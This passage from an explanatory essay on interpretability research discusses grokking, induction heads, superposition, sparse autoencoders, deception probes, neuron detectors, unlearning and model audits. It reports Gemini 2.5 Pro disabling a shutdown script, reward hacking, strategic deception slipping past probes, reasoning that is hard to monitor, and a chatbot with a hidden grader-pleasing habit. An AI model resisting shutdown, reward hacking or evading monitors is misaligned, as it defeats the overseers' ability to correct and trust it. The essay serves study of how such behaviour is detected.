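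Their answer depends on the network's logits, the scores it gives to each possible answer. Once all the training answers are right, the network can still reduce its error by making the logits larger, which makes it more confident. Larger logits usually require larger weights, and weight decay penalises those:

total loss = prediction error + α × ½ × (overall size of the weights)²,

where α sets the strength of the penalty. A circuit is efficient if it produces large logits from small weights. If the general circuit is more efficient than the memorising one, training can keep lowering the total loss by strengthening the first and weakening the second. Test accuracy improves late because the general circuit takes longer to learn.

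Varma and colleagues checked that these ingredients are enough by simulating two fixed lookup tables, one general and one memorised, and letting training adjust the strength of each. The simulation showed the usual delayed improvement. When they made the general table less efficient than the memorised one, test loss never fell. When both tables could grow equally fast, test loss fell along with training loss, without a delay.

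Up to this point the theory only fitted a curve that everyone had already seen, and several other theories fitted it too. One earlier proposal was that the network wanders at random among solutions that all fit the training data. Stated that loosely, it is compatible with a delay of any length. Xander Davies and co-workers had come closer. They proposed that the network slowly learns a general circuit favoured by its "inductive biases", its built-in preference for some solutions over others. Varma and colleagues replaced that preference with efficiency, which they could measure, and then asked how efficiency should change with the amount of training data.

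The general circuit already handles new examples, so adding more should not affect its efficiency. The memorising circuit has to store nearly every new example, so it should become less efficient. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the general circuit always needs 12 units of weight to reach a certain logit and the memorising circuit needs one unit for every 100 examples. The memorising circuit then needs less weight than the general one until the dataset reaches 1,200 examples, and more after that. Varma and colleagues call this crossover point the critical dataset size. It should not depend on the strength of weight decay, because weight decay penalises the weights of both circuits alike.

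They tested this on one-layer transformers that learned addition modulo 113, the task Nanda and colleagues had used. To measure memorisation alone, they trained networks on random labels, which leave nothing general to learn. To measure the general circuit alone, they trained networks on large datasets and checked that more than 95% of the size of the logits came from the known waves. With more data, the memorising networks needed larger weights to reach the same logits and the general ones did not, although results varied considerably between random starts.

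The theory also made a stranger prediction, that a network that has already grokked should stop generalising if it is trained further on a small enough part of the same data. The network already answers all of those examples correctly and sees nothing new. But below a critical dataset size, memorising is more efficient than the general solution, so the network should switch to memorising. Varma and colleagues call this ungrokking. When they tried it, test accuracy fell from 100% to nearly zero once the dataset was small enough. The drop was sharp, as they had predicted, and it came at almost exactly the same dataset size whatever the strength of weight decay. They found the same effect on many other tasks.

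They also looked for semi-grokking. Near the critical dataset size the two circuits are about equally efficient, so a network might mix both and generalise only partly. They trained 200 networks, ten at each of 20 dataset sizes from 1,500 to 2,050 examples (about 12 to 16% of the full table). At least six showed clear semi-grokking at the end of training, and the one they show in detail levelled off at 83% test accuracy. Many more stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs before generalising fully, and they guess that many of the semi-grokking runs would have done the same with more training.

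Ungrokking is stronger evidence for the theory than semi-grokking. Semi-grokking did not strictly follow from the theory, which also allowed one circuit to win outright, so not finding it would have been only weak evidence against the theory. The theory did predict ungrokking, and it would have counted heavily against the theory if the networks had kept their accuracy on the smaller dataset, or lost it at a different dataset size for each strength of weight decay. As far as Varma and colleagues knew, nobody had reported ungrokking before, so they could not have shaped the theory around a published result.

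One rival account attributes grokking to sudden spikes in the loss, but most of the networks in these experiments grokked without any. *Omnigrok*, which also led to the discovery of new effects, is compatible with the efficiency account. Varma and colleagues treat it as covering a case in which large starting weights make the network learn the general solution more slowly.

The theory's main weakness is that networks sometimes grok without weight decay. Varma and colleagues accept that their explanation is incomplete, and suggest that ordinary training has some other effect that favours efficient circuits. That may well be true, but they added it to accommodate a known exception, and it has not yet had a test comparable to ungrokking.

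### Faithfulness and explanatory virtues

Researchers have also proposed standards for judging an explanation of a network before the explanation has predicted anything. Ayonrinde and Jaburi include falsifiability in their definition of mechanistic interpretability and distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the network's activity, layer by layer, over a stated range of inputs.

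Modular addition shows why it matters to check a network's internals as well as its outputs. A lookup table and the rotation algorithm give identical answers, so no test of outputs could distinguish them, but researchers can look inside the network for the waves that the rotation algorithm requires. This check rules out many explanations that would otherwise fit the same behaviour.

The same two researchers have also proposed judging explanations of networks by explanatory virtues, such as simplicity and the power to unify different findings. Philosophers disagree about whether a simpler explanation is more likely to be true. Douglas thinks we should not infer that it is. In her view, simplicity and scope make an explanation easier to think with and therefore to test, so they are good reasons to investigate it next.

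Both standards help someone choose between explanations of a finished network, but neither makes an explanation apply to other networks. A complete and perfectly faithful description of the grokked network would consist of angles, waves and weights, so nobody could learn from it alone that further training on a smaller dataset would destroy the circuit. To predict that, Varma and colleagues needed a theory of how training comes to favor one circuit over another.

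### A scale for grading the evidence

The evidence for an explanation can be graded by how much its authors have risked.

| Grade | What the researchers have shown | Example | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fits known data | The account agrees with results they already had | Induction heads form in the same window as in-context learning | Whether other accounts fit equally well |
| 2. Survives intervention | Changing the part named in the account changes a familiar behaviour as expected | Removing frequencies from the grokked network; smeared keys | Whether the account implies anything new |
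| 3. Predicts new effects | The account implied an effect that nobody had seen, and they found it | Ungrokking | When a transition will happen in an ordinary run |
| 4. Forecasts timing | They recorded when a model would acquire a behaviour, and it did so at about that time | None of the explanations described so far | Whether the method works for unfamiliar abilities |

Each claim is graded separately, so a single paper can contain claims at several grades. Varma and colleagues reached the third grade on how dataset size affects generalisation. They have no grade on timing, because they could not explain why the delay before grokking grows so steeply as the dataset shrinks, and they list this as an unsolved puzzle. Researchers can also reach a higher grade without first reaching the lower ones, as they have with forecasts from scaling laws.

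Careful interventions may be enough to support a claim about the mechanism in one saved checkpoint. A claim that the mechanism will survive further training needs at least the third grade, because ungrokking shows that a circuit can pass every test and then disappear when the data change. A claim that no dangerous ability will appear before the next round of tests needs the fourth grade.

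## Generating hypotheses and building intuitions

An explanation can be useful in a new model before anyone knows whether it holds there, because researchers can use it to decide where to look first. Pythia-6.9B, an openly available language model, has 1,024 attention heads, so a researcher searching for a two-head circuit behind some ability would have more than half a million pairs to consider. A researcher who suspects induction heads can instead score every head on repeated random tokens and start with the 20 or so that score highest, though the hypothesis is still untested at that point.

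### From an old explanation to a test

Turning the suspicion into a test takes five steps.

1. **Name the mechanism** precisely enough to recognise it in the new model. "It uses induction heads" needs a definition, such as a minimum score on repeated random tokens.
2. **Derive an observable consequence.** If induction heads let the model learn a task from examples in its prompt, removing them should lower its accuracy on such tasks.
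3. **Choose a simple baseline.** Removing any heads might damage the model, so the researchers should also remove the same number at random. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025), which studies models of up to a billion parameters, takes the random heads from the same layers as the induction heads, so that a difference in depth cannot explain the result.
4. **Fix in advance what would count against the idea.** The team might agree to drop it if removing induction heads costs less than two percentage points more accuracy than removing random ones. Otherwise someone can treat a tiny drop as confirmation, or explain away the absence of a drop by saying that other heads must have compensated.
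5. **Run the test** on tasks that played no part in choosing the heads.

### Do induction heads explain learning from examples?

Large language models can often do a new task after seeing a few examples of it in the prompt, an ability called few-shot learning. After Olsson and colleagues published their work, many people took induction heads to be the main cause of this ability. Two other groups then found attention heads whose output seemed to contain a compact summary of the task, called a function vector. When they added this vector to the model's calculation, the model could do the task without useful examples. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two kinds of head in 12 models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters.

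To find function-vector heads, they took a task such as giving the opposite of a word and recorded each head's average output over many prompts, each with ten worked examples. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompts no longer demonstrated the task, and put one head's average output back in:

function-vector score = P(right answer with the head's average output put back) − P(right answer on the shuffled prompt).

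A head that raised the probability of the right answer from 5% to 25% would score 0.20.

The top 2% of heads by function-vector score were mostly different from the top 2% by induction score. Seven of the 12 models had no overlap, and the other five had 5 to 15%. But the two scores were related. In most models, a typical function-vector head scored higher for induction than about 90 to 95% of the model's heads, and the reverse also held. Removing the best induction heads would therefore also remove some of the model's function-vector heads.

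Yin and Steinhardt dealt with this by running the experiment twice. The first time, they removed the highest-scoring heads of each kind, from 1 to 20% of all the heads in the model. The second time, they skipped any head in the top 2% on the other score. They removed a head by replacing its output with its average output, which disturbs the rest of the network less than setting it to zero. They measured accuracy on 19 tasks they had not used to find the function-vector heads, and compared the results with the effect of removing random heads.

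In the first version, removing function-vector heads did the most damage, but removing induction heads also did more than removing random ones. In the second, removing induction heads from models with more than a billion parameters did about as much damage as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still cut accuracy substantially. The difference between the two kinds grew with model size. In the smallest model, they mattered about equally, so researchers who had studied only models of that size would have had no reason to doubt the induction-head account.

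Olsson and colleagues may still have been right about what they measured. Their score compares a model's loss early and late in a text, and when Yin and Steinhardt used a version of it, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in all but the smaller models. Olsson and colleagues had noticed that, oddly, removing most other heads appeared to improve the score. A model that has become worse at ordinary prediction has more to gain from the earlier text, so its score can rise. This makes the score a poor substitute for few-shot accuracy, but people who applied the explanation of the score to few-shot accuracy had assumed that both measured the same ability.

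The induction-head idea still led to a new hypothesis. Yin and Steinhardt conjecture that induction is a stepping stone to the more complex mechanism of function-vector heads. In the seven Pythia models, induction heads formed at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many of the function-vector heads had earlier scored highly for induction, and no head changed in the opposite direction. Few-shot accuracy began to rise at about the time the induction heads formed, so they may have helped at first, even though the larger models hardly depend on them once trained. Yin and Steinhardt suggest removing induction heads during training to see how this affects the formation of function-vector heads. Alternatively, the heads that changed may have taken on several jobs and merely look less like induction heads as a result, but this fits poorly with how much removing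 function-vector heads with low induction scores harms performance.

### Packing many concepts into few neurons

Superposition, another idea that researchers developed in small models, has directed far more of the field's effort. A neuron in an artificial network is a unit that produces one number. Early researchers hoped that each neuron would stand for one concept, but in an image-recognition network they found one that responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and they called such neurons polysemantic. To explain them, Nelson Elhage and co-workers proposed in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) that a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons. Each concept would have its own direction, a particular mixture of activity across the neurons, with some interference between concepts.

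*God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, an introduction for general readers, gives an example in which two neurons represent five concepts. The activity of the two neurons can be represented as a point on a plane, and the five concepts as arrows from the centre, 72 degrees apart. One reads a concept by measuring how far the point lies along its arrow.

- **One concept present.** Its own reading is 1.00. Its two neighbours read cos 72° = 0.31 and the other two read cos 144° = −0.81. If the network ignores everything below 0.5, it gets the right answer.
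- **Two concepts present that are not neighbours.** Each reads 1.00 − 0.81 = 0.19, while the one between them reads 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62. The network now detects a concept that is absent and misses both of those that are present.

Packing concepts like this works only if they rarely occur together. If the five concepts appear independently, each in 1% of inputs, two or more will occur together in about 0.1% of inputs, but if each appears in 50% of inputs, that rises to 81%.

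Elhage and co-workers found arrangements of this kind in small networks trained on artificial data, and suspected that real networks did the same. In a passage quoted in *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity*, they said that the best validation of a toy model was whether its predictions matched what researchers observed. But polysemantic neurons are weak evidence for superposition, because *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* gives three other ways a neuron could come to respond to several concepts. In the simplest, with two concepts and two neurons, "cat" makes both neurons positive, and "car" makes the first positive and the second negative. The first neuron then responds to both concepts, even though the network has enough neurons to give each concept its own.

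### Sparse autoencoders

If networks do pack concepts together, reading neurons one at a time will not reveal much, and researchers need a way to recover the directions. They developed sparse autoencoders for this purpose. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that learns from the activity of one layer of the model. It converts the layer's list of numbers into a much longer list, whose entries are called features, and then tries to rebuild the original list from the features. Training minimises

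reconstruction error + λ × (sum of the sizes of the features),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. A layer might have 4,000 numbers and its autoencoder 64,000 features, of which the penalty keeps all but a hundred or so at zero for any one token. The hope is that with so few in use at a time, each feature will come to stand for one concept. Nothing in the formula refers to concepts, however, so people still have to check what each feature responds to.

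*Anthropic decoded the vectors Claude uses to represent abstract concepts* (Lee, 2024) describes features in Claude 3 Sonnet for deception, bioweapons and the Golden Gate Bridge. When Anthropic strengthened the bridge feature, the model kept mentioning the bridge.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. In 2025, Kramár and other members of the team published negative results and gave the research lower priority. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, explains the team's reasons more fully. The team had expected autoencoders to improve probes, which are simple classifiers that read some property of a text from the model's internal activity. It thought a probe built from a few interpretable features would keep working on unfamiliar kinds of text, but this turned out to be mostly false. Autoencoders also did poorly at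 making a model forget chosen knowledge. When Anthropic wanted to suppress Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness that it was being tested, autoencoders did no better than steering, a simpler method that adds or subtracts a direction in the model's activity.

The team does mention a study in which autoencoders made better detectors of personal information, although not on English text alone. Autoencoders were also good at finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as internal signs of whether the model has information about a particular person or place. The team concluded that autoencoders are a powerful tool for discovery, but that researchers who already know what they are looking for do better to build a dataset and study it directly.

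The team also criticized how it had measured progress. It had compared autoencoders by how accurately they rebuilt the model's activity with a given number of active features. New designs kept reducing the error, but the team could not say how low it had to be or what a lower error would let anyone do.

All this counts more against the autoencoder than against superposition. A network could pack its concepts as Elhage and co-workers suggested even if the penalty in the formula led the autoencoder to the wrong directions.

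### A second look at the cat and the car

On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the American interpretability company Goodfire argued that researchers had misread the early evidence for superposition, some of which he had helped to produce. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, he co-wrote the 2020 work on circuits in image networks and later launched OpenAI's project to explain neurons automatically. Cammarata now thinks that the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape shared by cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that it also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

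He thinks most apparent mixtures arise because a neuron's meaning branches out during training. For example, one neuron in a language model responded first to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

His main figures come from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a large open model. A neuron's activity can go above or below zero, and he counts the two directions, or poles, separately. He estimates that nearly 90% of the poles have one main function and about 7% have two related functions, with 2 to 4% still unexplained. In 2023 he could interpret only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. He now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 of them.

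The two figures for GPT-2 XL are not comparable. In the 2023 project, a neuron passed if a short explanation written by GPT-4 accounted for more than half of the variation in its activity. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* gives the number that passed as 5,203. A neuron with one main meaning can still fail that test if much of its activity comes from things the explanation does not cover. The sample of 500 neurons is large enough, with a margin of error of only about four percentage points. Finding out how much of the improvement is real would require applying the 2023 test to the new labels.

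Neel Nanda, who led the analysis of the grokked addition network and now leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK. He thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. Whether the "do it yourself" neuron has one meaning or several does depend on how loose the definition is. He also worries, according to Hindustan Times, that labels for single neurons cannot guarantee a complete picture, because a harmless-looking neuron could contribute to something dangerous in combination with others. Even counting only pairs, a network with a million neurons has about 500 billion combinations.

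*The Beauty of Something Grown*, a sympathetic commentary, acknowledges that Cammarata may be wrong, or may be right about neurons but wrong about the implications. Cammarata calls his own essay a working hypothesis, and a technical paper is still to come.

The V-shape label is also an after-the-fact explanation, but it is easy to test. If it is right, the neuron should respond to a pointed roof and not to a round-faced cat. A team could use both this label and the old "cats and cars" label to write down predictions for 1,000 new images before showing them to the network, then compare which predictions were more accurate.

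### What an intuition is worth

The idea of superposition seems to have guided research both well and badly. It gave researchers a reason to look beyond single neurons, and the tool they built as a result found things they had not expected. It may also have discouraged them from asking what cats and cars that activate the same neuron have in common, because there need not be an answer if a network packs concepts together arbitrarily. How much time they lost depends on whether Cammarata is right. The idea of two competing circuits in a grokking network was a better guide, since it led Varma and colleagues to ungrokking.

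Hardly anyone measures how often such intuitions lead to results. Researchers publish the ones that did and usually say nothing about the others. Even for sparse autoencoders, which the field spent years studying, *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2026) found that earlier work had suggested they separate concepts better than neurons do, but had not checked this by quantitatively comparing concept activations.

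A team could log where each idea came from, how long it took to test, and whether it passed. Suppose a team tests ten ideas from toy models for two weeks each, and one passes. The team has spent 20 weeks to find that idea, which is worthwhile only if it would have found less in the same time by trying simple methods directly on the new model.

### Practical tasks and curiosity

The DeepMind team proposes testing ideas early on what it calls proxy tasks. These are objective tasks on today's models that stand in for the real goal, which usually concerns future models and so can't be tested directly yet. A proxy task can be practical, but correctly predicting the effect of an intervention also counts. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends starting with low-effort methods, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning, and designing new ones only when those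 have failed.

While working through a series of maths problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it had finished. Researchers investigated this apparent resistance to human control by reading the model's reasoning, although an interpretability team might easily have started by searching for a circuit. The reasoning suggested that the model was confused by two conflicting instructions. When the researchers told it that shutdown took priority over everything else, it always complied.

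The team allows curiosity-driven exploration for a limited time. It aims to find out within two weeks whether a direction is promising, and recommends extending an exploration at most once if no proxy task has emerged. It expects stronger justification for work on toy models and very small language models, because their quirks may not appear in frontier models. It also admits that proxy tasks can mislead. A lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", would score perfectly on a test made up of such admissions but miss strategic deception.

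Supporters of basic science reply that people can seldom predict what a discovery will be useful for. One reply to the DeepMind post gives the example of Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before they had invented them. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that researchers who pursue both understanding and a score will end up pursuing only the score. Cammarata's essay gives this side some support, because it is hard to think of a practical task that would have led anyone to return to an old picture of a cat and a car.

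The DeepMind team concedes that the most important insights may come from undirected work, and its members disagree about how much of it the field should do. They think the next researcher to join the field should probably be more pragmatic, because curiosity-driven work already attracts more people than its results justify. Whether they are right is hard to settle without better records of what each approach has produced. Barez and colleagues treat pragmatic and ambitious interpretability as separate orientations, each with its own goals and trade-offs.

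Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic works somewhere between the two. The team starts from an interesting question and explores freely until they think they understand what is going on, and often only then tests the explanation on an objective task. The DeepMind team considers them unusually successful at this. Their approach is compatible with a safety argument because an assessor can judge the final test without knowing how the researchers arrived at the explanation. Without that test, the explanation can justify the developer's choice of where to look, but it is not evidence about what the model will do.

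## Detecting a known circuit in another model

Once researchers have explained a mechanism in one model, they can look for it in others without repeating the whole analysis. For example, a developer might screen every new model for a circuit that produced dangerous behaviour in an old one. This requires no forecast, because the developer is checking an existing model for a known circuit.

### From a mechanism to a detector

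The team first defines a signature, a measurable sign of the mechanism. It then sets a cut-off using models it already knows to have or lack the mechanism, applies the test to the new model, and confirms the result by intervening on that model. Induction heads are a simple example.

The prefix-matching score identifies induction heads by measuring how much of a head's attention goes where an induction head's should. Olsson and colleagues calculated it on repeated sequences of 25 random tokens, leaving out the most and least common tokens. In the shorter sequence A B C D A B C D, an induction head should attend from the second A to the first B, from the second B to the first C, and from the second C to the first D. A head that puts 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 of its attention in the right place at these three positions scores the average, 0.8. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic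 Memory* (2024) uses a version of the score in which a head that always matches perfectly scores 1.

The definition of an induction head has to be exact. Olsson and colleagues describe attention to the tokens that "preceded" the same token in earlier repeats, and a programmer who took that literally would search for a different kind of head. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) uses the clearer phrase "directly followed".

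Researchers also disagree about whether one score is enough. The original definition of an induction head requires both prefix matching and copying. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism* uses prefix matching alone, on the grounds that less relevant heads often copy well too. It found that about 3% of the heads in Meta's open model Llama-3-8B, or roughly 30 of 1,024, scored 0.3 or more. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) set a cut-off on both scores and found only seven induction heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a later model with the same number of heads. Because the tests differ as well as the models, a count of induction heads means little without the cut-offs.

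The team needs heads it has already identified to choose a cut-off. Ordinary one-layer models can supply the negative examples, because a single layer cannot form the two-head circuit. Two-layer models whose circuits researchers have worked out can supply the positive ones. The team picks a cut-off that separates the two groups, then measures the error rate on other known models that it didn't use to make the choice. Even if only one ordinary head in 200 passes by accident, the test will wrongly label about five heads as induction heads in a model with 1,024 heads. Heads may also vary more in a large model than in a small one, which would make the true error rate higher than the measured one.

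The score depends only on where a head attends, so the same code works on any ordinary transformer. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) ran the test on eight small models. The top head in each scored between 0.869 and 0.978, while a random head would score about 0.011. *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (2022) had already used the same kind of test on OPT-66B, a model with 66 billion parameters.

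Confirming a detected circuit takes more work. *Reading Without a Reader* removed the highest-scoring head from each model and compared the harm to the model's ability to complete copied sequences with the harm from removing each of 24 random heads. In three of the models (OPT-125M, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M), removing the induction head did significantly more damage. The p-value was 0.04 each time, the lowest possible when ranking one head among 25. In the GPT-2 models the effect was weak or not significant, even though their top heads had easily passed the detection test. Removing the block of neurons in the same layer often did as much damage as removing the head, or more. In Pythia-70M, removing the neurons changed the score by 2.16, while removing the head changed it by 1.41.

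### Linear probes

No one has a circuit diagram for deception that could play the part of the prefix-matching score. To detect safety-relevant states like this, researchers mostly use linear probes, which learn a signature from labelled examples. The researchers collect texts in which the model is deceptive and texts in which it is honest, and record the activity of one layer on each. The probe multiplies every number in that activity by a weight and adds up the results:

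score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b.

The x's are the layer's activity, and training sets the w's and b so that deceptive examples score above zero and honest ones below. Suppose the layer's activity is only two numbers, the weights are 2 and −1, and b is −0.5. The probe would flag activity of (1.0, 0.4), which scores 1.1, but not (0.3, 0.8), which scores −0.7.

A real layer may have 4,000 numbers. A probe with that many weights can almost always fit 200 examples perfectly, even if the labels are random, so only its accuracy on fresh examples counts. Barez and colleagues add that high accuracy shows only that the probe can decode the information from the model's activity, not that the model uses it.

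A probe is also specific to the model it was trained on. The 700th number in a layer will generally represent something else in another model, so the team has to train a new probe. The team can reuse the labelled texts and whatever it learned about which layers to read.

Demand for such detectors is growing because developers expect to learn less from what models write. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. It also cites OpenAI's finding that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Some companies already offer probes for this purpose. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking (earning the training reward without doing the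 task as intended) and claims that probes can detect it in real time. Goodfire has a commercial interest in this claim because it sells interpretability tools, and the signal is the kind of correlation Barez and colleagues warn about.

### Probes on unfamiliar data

Probes usually do well on examples like those they were trained on. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) tested deception probes on styles of text missing from their training data, using Google's Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Probes with ordinary training were fragile, and they seemed to get worse as the models got larger, which would be a problem for frontier models.

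Kumar then trained probes on a wider range of styles and tested them on styles they had not been trained on. Their average AUC was between 0.979 and 0.983 for both the 4-billion-parameter and 27-billion-parameter models. AUC is the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen deceptive text higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The narrow range of styles in the earlier training data had caused the apparent problem with large models.

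This result is encouraging, but AUC measures only how a probe ranks texts, and a detector also needs a cut-off. If a new style raises every score by 2, the ranking and the AUC stay the same, but a cut-off chosen on the old styles may flag nearly everything. A team that relies on a probe should therefore ask for the error rates at the cut-off it will use.

A new kind of deception is a harder test than a new style. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, studied probes trained on pairs of contrasting instructions, such as to be honest or to lie. Earlier such probes had sometimes failed in simple situations and flagged responses that were not deceptive. The best single probe for all kinds of deception improved AUC by only 0.032. Using a different probe for each kind improved it by 0.108, but the researchers chose these probes after seeing the results. Their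 experiments on synthetic data suggest that a team could do as well choosing probes in advance if it knew which kind of deception to expect.

The choice of instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in how well the probes worked, so two teams with the same model and the same method could reach quite different conclusions. Natarajan and colleagues advise organisations to list the specific threats they are worried about and use a probe for each. This misses any threat that nobody has thought of, and false alarms accumulate as probes are added. Ten probes that each wrongly flag 5% of harmless responses will together flag about 40% of them, if their errors are independent.

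### Neurons as detectors

Probes need labelled examples, which may be scarce for a rare or new kind of harm. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), working in the Anthropic Fellows programme, tried to do without them. They searched open-weight models for neurons that already responded to the kind of text they wanted to find, rather than training a detector.

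Either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose each neuron using the passages that activated it most, automated descriptions of those passages, and a readout of what the neuron contributes to the model's output. The chosen neuron's activity on a new text then served as the detector's score.

These neurons generally detected harmful text better than searching for keywords or for text similar to a query, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. So a team with good examples of a harm will probably get a more accurate detector by training on them than by understanding the model's neurons. For a team without examples, knowing what the neurons do appears to be useful, and a keyword list is the baseline for comparison. Steering the models' behaviour with the neurons' outputs also worked about as well as trained methods, which is some evidence that the chosen neurons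 do more than correlate with their concepts.

Choosing neurons by their descriptions can go wrong. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that contributes the name "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's automated description does not mention John. Someone who had seen it respond only to the password cracker might use it to detect hacking, and it would then also flag texts about the Bible. By the researchers' own measure, this neuron adds a single concept, because it contributes the same name each time. They estimate that neurons add two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. But a neuron that adds a single concept can still be a poor detector, because that concept can appear in both dangerous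 and harmless texts.

### What a clean result is worth

Suppose a developer screens 1,000 models with a detector for a mechanism that researchers have already explained. Twenty of the models are dangerous, all because of this mechanism. The detector catches 90% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones, so it flags 18 dangerous models and 49 harmless ones. It clears the other 933, two of which are dangerous. A cleared model therefore has about a 0.2% chance of being dangerous, compared with 2% before screening.

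Now suppose another 20 of the 1,000 models are dangerous through a mechanism nobody knows about. The detector can't distinguish them from the harmless models, so it flags one by accident and clears the other 19.

| | Known mechanism only | Known and unknown mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous before screening | 20 of 1,000 (2%) | 40 of 1,000 (4%) |
| Flagged, dangerous | 18 | 19 |
| Flagged, harmless | 49 | 48 |
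| Total flagged | 67 | 67 |
| Dangerous among those cleared | 2 of 933 (0.2%) | 21 of 933 (2.3%) |

The developer sees 67 flags and 933 clean results in both cases, so it cannot tell from the screening which case it is in. A better detector would hardly help, because even if it caught every model with the known mechanism, 19 of the 931 models it cleared (2.0%) would still be dangerous. The risk from the unknown mechanism is about 2% both before and after screening.

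When the detector finds nothing, the developer in the example can therefore say only that the model is very unlikely to be dangerous through the known mechanism. To say that the model is unlikely to be dangerous at all, the developer needs other evidence, such as tests of what the model can do.

Even the narrower claim depends on the 90% detection rate, which someone has to measure on models known to be dangerous, and there may not be many of those. If the team tested the detector on 20 such models and it caught 18, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 70%. The detector would then miss six of the 20 dangerous models in the first example, and the chance that a cleared model is dangerous would be 0.6%, three times the original estimate.

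### When the signature and the behaviour come apart

A model can produce a familiar behaviour through a different mechanism from the one already known. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement* studied what it calls opinion heads, which are attention heads that become involved when a prompt names a particular answer, as when a user says what they believe. None of the ten strongest opinion heads passed the test for induction heads, and all ten scored no better than chance on copying, even though repeating the user's answer looks like copying. A team that screened for this kind of sycophancy by looking for induction heads would have examined seven heads, all of them the wrong ones. Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with function-vector heads, and there too a detector for one kind would mostly miss the other.

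Further training can change what a signal means while the detector stays the same. The closest evidence comes from unlearning, which is training meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge. Shone and Dunlap examined 23 public models after unlearning. According to Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026), the methods that scored best on the standard test made certain neurons respond 20 to 100 times more strongly to cybersecurity text, but still weakly to other text. The extra activity added noise that disrupted the model's answers.

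A team might build a detector that reads one of these neurons and set its cut-off at 1 to catch only explicit instructions for an attack. In the original model, ordinary cybersecurity text produces activity of 0.1. After unlearning, the same text produces at least 2 and would set the detector off. Unlearning changes a model on purpose, and a stretch of ordinary training may change any one neuron much less. Still, the team can check for drift with little effort by keeping a fixed set of labelled texts and measuring the detector's error rates on them at every checkpoint it screens.

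A detector can also find a mechanism that contributes little to the model's behaviour. The high-scoring heads in the GPT-2 models may be an example, since removing the top one made little difference. Other heads may instead have compensated for its removal, as happened in the experiments by Singh and colleagues. Removing all the high-scoring heads together would help distinguish these possibilities. If performance barely changes, the model probably does not depend on them for that task.

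Detecting an unused mechanism is not always a false alarm. The 23 models in the unlearning study seemed to have lost their knowledge of cybersecurity, because their accuracy on 1,987 multiple-choice questions had fallen towards chance. Shone and Dunlap then compared the probabilities that each model gave to the text of each possible answer. In 14 of the models, the right answer still had the highest probability for most of the questions that the original model had got right. With some unlearning methods, the model seemed to compute the answer in its middle layers and suppress it near the end.

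In some of these models, restoring a small group of altered neurons brought back the lost answers, while restoring randomly chosen neurons did almost nothing. If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with the skill to find those neurons can do the same, so a detector that reports knowledge the model no longer shows may give a useful warning. The study did not test whether any of these models could help someone carry out an attack.

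## Auditing a finished model and finding the cause of an incident

A detector is useful to someone who already knows what to look for, but an auditor often has only a finished model and doesn't know what, if anything, is wrong with it. Because the model already exists, the auditor can talk to it, read its internal activity and repeat an experiment as often as necessary. Explanations found after the fact may be enough for this job, since it concerns only the model's present weights.

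### How an audit proceeds

Suppose a chatbot has an odd habit of putting chocolate in recipes, and its auditors don't know this. They begin by holding many conversations with it, varying its instructions and looking for patterns in its behaviour. They may also write the first few words of its reply themselves and let it continue, which is called prefilling. After a while they notice the chocolate, and also that the chatbot rarely advises anyone to see a doctor. The two habits may have a common cause or be unrelated.

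The auditors then search the model's internal activity while it writes a recipe. They might use a sparse autoencoder and find that a feature for "what graders like" is active whenever chocolate appears. At this point they have a suspicion based on a correlation.

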